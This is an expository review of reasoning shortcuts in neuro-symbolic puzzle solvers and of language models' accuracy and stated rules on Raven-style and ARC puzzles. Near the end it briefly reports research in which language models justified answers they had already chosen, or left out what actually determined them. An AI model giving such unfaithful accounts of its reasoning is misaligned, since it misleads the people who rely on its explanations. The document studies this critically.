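The kind of network determines which relabellings are possible. Suppose the task is to determine whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits together has 15 shortcuts. If the network must apply the same reader to each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to exchange 0 and 1. PrAE's frontend has a similar restriction, because it applies one network to every region of every panel.

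If the count is zero, the theory guarantees that any model that fits the training distribution perfectly has learned the intended meanings for the combinations of values in that distribution. The guarantee also requires that the backend cannot become more certain of its output by mixing two readings that lead to different outputs. Backends that add up probabilities, as PrAE's does, generally meet this condition.

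PrAE and ALANS do not fit their data perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. A result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, which Marconato and colleagues also describe, does allow for errors. For networks that read *k* objects separately, it bounds the error in the readings by roughly the *k*-th root of the error in the output. The result holds only if *k* copies of one value always give a different output from *k* copies of another. Sums of digits meet this condition, since 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 differ, but matrix puzzles don't, because a matrix with only one colour follows the constant rule whichever colour it is. Even if they did, the bound would be loose, since with eight panels an output error of 1 percent would only limit the reading error to roughly 56 percent.

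### When the model learns the rules too

The sum puzzle that exposes reversed colours in PrAE would not expose them in ALANS, because the ALANS backend learns a different rule that compensates for the frontend's error. In the toy code, ALANS searches for a power of *S* that turns the first two readings of a row into the third. The rows 8, 6, 5 and 7, 4, 2 both require *S*⁻⁹, which means "add the first two and subtract nine". For the bottom row, this rule gives 6 + 6 − 9 = 3. The candidate that the frontend reads as 3 has the true colour 6, which is the correct answer. The rule label would not reveal the reversal either, because the rule's form is still binary.

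*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that learn both the symbols and the rules. It defines a model as having the intended semantics if its symbols match the true ones apart from their order and a reversible renaming, and if its rules undo these changes. ALANS with reversed colours would meet this definition in the sum puzzle. The label "colour 3" would be wrong, but a person could correct all the labels with a conversion table.

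A joint reasoning shortcut is a combination of symbols and rules that fits the training data but lacks the intended meaning. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second parity from the first.

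| Pair | Example | Parities | First minus second | Is the sum odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | No (0) |
| Odd, odd | 3, 5 | 1, 1 | 0 | No (0) |
| Odd, even | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | Yes (1) |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | −1 | Yes (1) |

The subtraction works for every pair in training but fails on the kind left out of training. No conversion table can repair this model, because it no longer distinguishes 2 from 4. Given the correct rule, the model could still have reduced the digits to parities, but it would have handled the new pairs correctly.

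Bortolotti and colleagues count joint shortcuts by taking every combination of a relabelling and a rule and subtracting those with the intended semantics. They prove that if no deterministic shortcuts remain, a model that fits the data perfectly must have the intended semantics, under conditions similar to those for fixed rules. Their experiments suggest that this is hard to achieve. On several tasks, joint shortcuts severely affected the models they trained, and remedies that work with fixed rules often failed even in combination. The models also tended to learn rules much simpler than the intended ones.

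A fixed list of rules limits what a backend can solve, but it also constrains what the frontend's symbols can mean. Replacing written rules with induction removes some of that constraint. ARLC and Learn-VRF avoid this problem in the experiments described earlier because they learn their rules from the true attribute values. ALANS learns both its symbols and its rules from pixels, so it depends more on its rule labels and on the assumption that values are evenly spaced.

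### Shortcuts as symmetries

Reversing the colours works because progressions look the same in both directions. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. They treat the rules and training examples as constraints on what each output of the frontend can mean, then check whether more than one labelling satisfies them all. They mostly consider one-to-one labellings.

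In their simplest example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Both sums stay the same if we swap the values within either pair or swap the two pairs, so eight labellings satisfy the constraints.

One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two values and check whether a constraint breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that every such swap must break a constraint if the task has no shortcuts, but they also show that a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The labellings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy this rule, although no swap of two values does. The test would also miss reversed colours, because exchanging all five pairs at once breaks no progression, even though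 exchanging only two colours breaks at least one.

Takemura and colleagues therefore use a logic solver to search for alternative labellings. If the solver finds one, their repair procedure picks an output whose meaning differs between that labelling and the intended one, fixes it to the intended meaning, and searches again. Given enough time, the procedure always ends with a single labelling. But deciding whether a task has shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest repair is also hard. The method needs explicit rules, so it could check PrAE's rule list but not a slot model with a learned reasoner.

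The theory also gives a lower bound on the number of labels a person has to supply. With *r* possible values and *k* shortcuts, the bound is the base-*r* logarithm of *k* + 1. In the example with eight labellings, two well-chosen labels are enough. For the reversed colours, one is enough, because no colour keeps its number when the scale is reversed. For the reversed shape types, one label is enough unless it is for the pentagon, which is in the middle of the scale and so keeps its number.

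### Remedies and their costs

Most experiments on reasoning shortcuts use handwritten digits, simple synthetic scenes or driving images, not Raven-style puzzles. They show which remedies can work, but not how well the remedies would work on RAVEN.

The most direct remedy is to train the frontend on labelled attribute values. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, this removed all shortcuts from tasks with digits and synthetic scenes, but not from a driving task. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of values, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. RAVEN's program produces these labels automatically, and NVSA solved far more 3x3 grids when trained on them. With photographs, someone has to pay for labels or accept the errors of a model that produces them.

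A version that requires less labelling uses a few labelled examples of each value as prototypes and makes the network classify new inputs by their similarity to them. It had the same successes and also failed on driving. It assumes that each value has a recognisable appearance, which seems reasonable for triangles and squares.

Training on several tasks constrains what the symbols mean without attribute labels, but the tasks have to complement each other. In the example with two sums of digits, also asking which digit is larger excludes the first shortcut but allows another, which reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Asking for the product as well as the sum still allows 2 to be exchanged with 3 and 4 with 5, although Marconato and colleagues say it would exclude every shortcut. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit settles the meanings. In RAVEN, the rule families serve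 as the different tasks, and arithmetic is especially valuable because it breaks symmetries that the other families leave intact.

Reconstruction, in which the network must also redraw its input, needs no labels. It prevents the frontend from merging values, but it cannot detect reversed colour numbering, since a decoder can learn that "9" means the colour numbered 0. It also needs an extra network and is hard to use on complex images.

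Other methods leave the shortcuts in place and try to flag them. An ordinary model is often very confident even about symbols with the wrong meaning. BEARS trains several frontends and encourages their labellings to differ while still giving correct outputs. If their labels for a symbol differ, the training data probably do not determine its meaning. Five to ten frontends are usually enough, and a person can then label the most uncertain values first.

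*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, by Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), obtains such warnings from one model. If the symmetries of the rules are known, one can average the model's readings over them:

*p̄*(*c*) = (1 / |*G*|) Σ *p*(*g*⁻¹*c*).

Here *G* is the set of relabellings that leave the output unchanged, |*G*| is the number of relabellings in it, and the sum is over every *g* in *G*. For the reversed colours, *G* contains the correct order and the reverse. If a frontend assigns 100 percent probability to colour 2, averaging changes this to 50 percent each for colours 2 and 7.

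Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on handwritten digits from 0 to 5. The training labels put 1 and 2 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in another, so the model could not learn to tell apart digits in the same group. The table shows the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on these digits. The NeSyDM model can represent dependencies between symbols.

| Method | Models trained | Training epochs | Group identified (%) | Calibration error |
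|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 4 | 99.6 | 0.588 |
| Averaged over symmetries | 1 | 4 | 99.6 | 0.013 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 40 | 99.7 | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7 | 0.102 |

Averaging gave the best warnings with the least computation, but the researchers had supplied it with the exact symmetries, which BEARS and NeSyDM did not receive in that form. The comparison therefore measures how much knowing the symmetries helps, not how well a method can discover them.

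PrAE's backend could not use these averaged readings because it treats the panels as independent. In a row with three panels of colour 2, each panel would have a 50 percent chance of being 2 and a 50 percent chance of being 7. Treated as independent, the panels would have only a 25 percent chance of all matching, although the row is constant under both labellings. The uncertainty is about which labelling applies to the whole puzzle, so the panels' values are linked. BEARS preserves this link if each frontend solves the puzzle with its own labelling before the results are combined. If the readings were averaged instead, the backend would have to keep using the original ones, and the averages could only be shown to the user.

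| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | Labelling, in the worst case for every combination | Removed all shortcuts with digits and synthetic scenes | Failed to remove all of them in driving |
| Labelled prototypes | A few labels for each value | The same as for attribute labels | Each value needs a recognisable appearance |
| Several tasks | Output labels for every task | Removed all shortcuts in tests with digits | The tasks must break each other's symmetries |
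| Reconstruction | An additional network | Removed all shortcuts in tests with digits | Cannot detect a one-to-one relabelling |
| BEARS | Five to ten frontends | Better warnings on several tasks | Does not correct the symbols |
| Averaging over symmetries | Working out the symmetries | Better warnings with digits | Does not correct the symbols |

### Which kinds of interpretability survive

A reasoning shortcut leaves the model's steps as readable as before, but diagnosing faults, as in the tables for PrAE and ALANS, requires the true attributes as well as the steps. Without those attributes, a person could see that PrAE had reported size 3, but not that the true size was 4.

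Symbols are sure to mean what their names say only if the rules, the data and the training method exclude every other meaning, which separating perception from reasoning does not ensure. Even when other meanings are excluded, a model with imperfect accuracy may misread many values. This also affects formal verification, in which software proves that a model always obeys some requirement. Marconato and colleagues point out that a proof that a car stops whenever its "pedestrian" output is active offers little protection if that output does not detect pedestrians.

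Editing the scene description still changes the answer as predicted, but the meaning of the result is less certain. In RAVEN, higher colour numbers stand for darker shades. If the frontend reverses this order, a person who raises the value to see the effect of a darker shape would be testing a lighter one.

Editing the image can reveal this error. If darkening a shape lowers the reported colour number, the scale is reversed. The test needs only a few edited panels, and it checks the connection between the picture and the symbol.

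## Language models given the scene description as text

Researchers can write out the true attributes from RAVEN's program as text and give them to a large language model, a network trained to continue text, instead of using a frontend to produce the scene description. The model then starts with perfect perception, as Li's transformer did, but it has no symbolic backend and must find the rules with the same network it uses for any other text. Its score shows how well a network can solve the puzzles without a rule list or an equation when it is given the correct attributes.

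### What the text already solves

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, give this example of a puzzle in text form:

| First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 5) | (6, 5, 5) | (4, 5, 5) |
| (4, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 3, 1) |
| (6, 1, 7) | (4, 1, 7) | ? |

Each bracketed triple is a panel with one shape, and each number is the value of one attribute. The first attribute takes the values 3, 4 and 6 in every row, and the other two stay constant along a row, so the answer is (3, 1, 7). The eight candidates are all the combinations of 3 or 7 for the first attribute, 1 or 2 for the second, and 7 or 5 for the third.

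The text description removes vision errors, but it also separates the attributes, leaves out distractions such as orientation, and puts each attribute's values on a numbered scale. Solving the puzzle doesn't require identifying which number stands for colour, so grounding doesn't matter here. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) discusses 2023 work in which language models did poorly on RAVEN until researchers encoded shape, colour and position in words. The paper argues that the large improvement shows the encoding itself solves part of the problem.

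In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu turned Raven's problems into matrices of digits and reported that language models did about as well as people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, caution that equal accuracy does not show that a model reasons as people do. They suggest also comparing which problems are hard for each and what errors each makes.

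### Ten panels in a row and a thousand values

I-RAVEN's test puzzles and their solutions are online, so a language model may have been trained on them. I-RAVEN-X generates new ones. It keeps the four rule families and the single central shape, but a row can have ten panels instead of three, and an attribute can have 1,000 values instead of ten. Under the sum rule, the value in the tenth panel is the sum of the values in the first nine.

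Camposampiero and colleagues tested two ordinary language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 (between July and October 2024) and Meta's Llama-3 70B. They also tested two reasoning models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows percent accuracy on whole puzzles and on attributes that follow an arithmetic rule.

| Model | I-RAVEN, puzzles | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | Ten panels and 1,000 values, puzzles | Ten panels and 1,000 values, arithmetic |
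|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 60.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalise far better to long rows and large numbers. They clearly do generalise better, but the gap between 8.4 and 65.8 percent is probably exaggerated. The reasoning models chose from eight candidates in which each attribute has only two values, so guessing gets half of the arithmetic attributes right. GPT-4 apparently had to write the value itself, without seeing the candidates. A solver that worked out 32 percent of the arithmetic attributes and guessed the rest would match R1's 65.8 percent. By the same calculation, o3-mini at high effort worked out 72 percent on I-RAVEN and 20 percent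 on the longer rows.

This weakness is hard to see in the scores for whole puzzles. Type never follows an arithmetic rule, and size and colour each follow one in a quarter of puzzles. About 56 percent of puzzles therefore have no arithmetic, 38 percent have it on one attribute and 6 percent on two. A solver that handled every other rule perfectly and guessed at arithmetic would score about 76.6 percent (56.3 + 18.8 + 1.6), the same as GPT-4.

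On the long rows, o3-mini did no better at high effort than at medium effort, although it wrote about 19,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle instead of 7,200. Larger numbers barely changed R1's arithmetic accuracy, which was 67.7 percent with 100 values and 65.8 percent with 1,000. The length of the rows therefore more likely explains the difficulty, although the researchers did not test long rows with only ten values.

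A longer sum requires only a small change to a symbolic backend. NVSA would only have to bind more vectors, though a person would have to rewrite its rules for ten panels. The scores above can't be used to compare language models with neuro-symbolic systems, because the I-RAVEN-X paper reports results only for language models. The same group published a comparison with a neuro-symbolic system separately.

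### Irrelevant attributes and uncertain readings

A perfect scene description also means the model doesn't have to ignore irrelevant details or handle uncertain readings, as it would with real images. I-RAVEN-X simulates both problems in text. It can add up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values. It can also make each value uncertain by replacing it with three neighbouring values and their probabilities, such as 916 (0.21), 917 (0.53) and 918 (0.26).

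The next table shows how the January 2025 models performed on puzzles with ten-panel rows and 1,000 values. Guessing would score 12.5 percent on puzzles and 50 percent on arithmetic attributes.

| Condition | o3-mini, puzzles | o3-mini, arithmetic | R1, puzzles | R1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values only | 81.0 | 60.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 45.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |
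| Strongest blurring | 75.6 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 46.4 |
| Both | 17.0 | 41.1 | 23.2 | 45.3 |

Either complication alone lowered arithmetic accuracy to about chance. Combining them hardly lowered it further, so the collapse in accuracy on whole puzzles must come mostly from the easier rules, which the models had handled well until then.

A probabilistic backend is well suited to uncertain readings. Suppose each of the nine values in a sum could be one too low, correct or one too high. The row then has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible readings, but only 19 possible totals. A backend can add the panels one at a time and keep a probability for each total, as in the abduction of 1 + 2 earlier, without listing every reading. A language model working in text must either write out long strings of products and keep them consistent, or choose one number per panel and lose the alternatives. Camposampiero and colleagues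 conclude that reasoning models cannot effectively explore several probabilistic outcomes at once.

The puzzles can be solved without weighing probabilities. The true value always has a probability above one half, so a solver could keep the most probable value from each set of three, discard the rest and recover the exact puzzle. The lower scores therefore show that the models often failed to find or carry out this simplification, which is different from being unable to weigh probabilities. Weighing them would matter with a real frontend, whose most probable value can be wrong, as PrAE's often was for size.

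The length of the prompts may explain much of the collapse, as the researchers acknowledge. The exact version of a ten-panel puzzle contains 111 numbers, counting the candidates. Ten irrelevant attributes raise this to 481, and blurring replaces each number with three values and three probabilities, which would make 2,886 numbers if it applied to every attribute. o3-mini may also have reached its 25,000-token limit on some puzzles, since it wrote 18,500 tokens on average in the combined condition. The researchers counted a missing answer as a choice of the first candidate. R1 wrote about 7,100 tokens on average, so the limit is unlikely to explain its collapse.

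The language models had to discard the irrelevant attributes themselves, whereas PrAE's designers discarded them by hand. A model that can run code could write the probabilistic calculation as a short program, but the paper reports no test of this. Its scores are for two models from the start of 2025, and models from late 2026 could do much better.

### Images against text

Many language models also accept images, so researchers can compare how the same model does with and without having to perceive the puzzle. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten such models on the NeuroCognition benchmark, which includes Raven-style puzzles as images and as text. The image version shows the matrix and candidate answers of a RAVEN puzzle in a single picture. In the text version, the model either chooses among eight candidates or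 writes its own answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. Asterisks mark models that ran with reasoning switched off because they had used up their output limits on these puzzles.

| Model | Text, eight candidates | Text, written answer | Image, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4* | 56.0 | 38.5 | 20.7 |
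| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast* | 69.0 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 41.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

Haznitrama and colleagues describe models as consistently doing better with text than with images. Of the ten models that chose from eight candidates, seven did better with text, but Qwen3-VL did about equally well with both and the two GLM models did better with images.

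These figures don't measure how much perception lowers accuracy, because the text puzzles are new puzzles rather than descriptions of the image puzzles. Their cells contain strings of characters, with rules such as "the number of vowels grows along the row". The model still has to extract the attributes by counting vowels or checking alphabetical order, so the text version doesn't supply a finished scene description. People also find the text puzzles hard, and nine volunteers who tried them rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. The image scores may be too high, since the benchmark uses the original RAVEN, with its answer-set shortcut.

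Two of the models showed the reverse of PrAE's pattern across layouts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 13 of 20 puzzles with 3x3 grids but only 5 of 20 with a left and a right part, and GPT-5 solved one of the left-right puzzles. The numbers are rough, with 20 puzzles per layout, but they suggest that accumulated uncertainty about many small shapes was not the main reason these models failed.

The researchers also listed possible kinds of rule in the prompt, a little like giving a model PrAE's rule list. On average, this made no significant difference in any version. They infer that the difficulty lies in the abstract reasoning, not in knowing which patterns to consider. That is plausible for text, but with images the same result would follow if perception were the problem, because a list of rules cannot correct a misread panel.

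*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though not with matrix puzzles. It tests models on the same 480 ConceptARC tasks as text and as images. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 represent the colours.

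OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1 percent of tasks from text and 5.6 percent from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0 and 4.2 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2 and 5.2 percent. People who worked from images scored 73 percent. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong. When o3 could also run Python, its score on images rose to 29.2 percent, while its score on text barely changed. The models often used Python to run computer-vision software on the images, so o3 was in effect building its own perception frontend.

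A model from late 2026 also did better with text than with images on a different kind of puzzle. In *CREATE* (2026), the solver has to find what several pictures have in common. For example, a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw all suggest pastries. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5 percent of these puzzles from the pictures and 90.0 percent when given the words instead. But models often failed because they took a picture too literally, answering "Denmark" for instance. They could see what was pictured but chose the wrong description of it, which is a different problem from misjudging the size of a square.

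### The rules that models state

A language model can state its rule in plain English, which looks more readable than a matrix from ALANS or a table from SLOT-DWN. Beger and colleagues asked their models to state a rule with every grid, then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An "intended" rule captures the idea the task's designers had in mind. An "unintended" rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

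In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 produced essentially that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. It also treats the colour codes as quantities, although the designers numbered the colours arbitrarily. In a text version of RAVEN, by contrast, the solver is usually meant to compare the numbers.

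The next table shows the percentage of all tasks on which each model gave the right grid and the percentage on which it stated the intended rule. The models could use Python. For text input, the rule figures combine the percentages that Beger and colleagues give separately for right and wrong grids.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Image: right grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
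| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's grasp of the abstract ideas when the puzzles are given as text and understate it when they are given as images. With images, accuracy understated the grasp of all three models, which often found the right idea but failed to produce the right grid. With text, it overstated the grasp of o3 and Gemini but not of Claude, which stated the intended rule about as often as it gave the right grid.

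A correct answer was also weaker evidence that the solver had found the intended rule when it came from o3 than when it came from a person. When o3 worked from text, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 9 percent, excluding rules too unclear to classify. However, the people worked from images and might also have found numerical shortcuts if given digits.

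A preliminary test with a later model suggests that the digits themselves matter. The researchers took ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is based, and replaced its ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". The tasks were otherwise the same, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in another. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the usual encoding during training. Such a change would not affect a backend that treats values as arbitrary labels, as NVSA does for distribute three.

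For each model, in both text and images, the stated rule accurately described the grid that the model had produced in more than 90 percent of the cases that could be judged. This match is much closer than the one between WReN's labels and its answers, and it makes the rules useful for finding out what went wrong.

But a match doesn't show that the rule produced the answer. Shah and colleagues cite research in which language models justified answers they had already chosen, or left out what had determined those answers. A stronger test would change the stated rule, have the model continue from there, and check whether the grid changes accordingly, as it would by design in PrAE.

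The models' stated rules also varied between attempts. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 48 text tasks. Each model's overall accuracy was stable, but its stated rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of tasks. A single stated rule is therefore a poor guide to how a model will approach the same puzzle next time.
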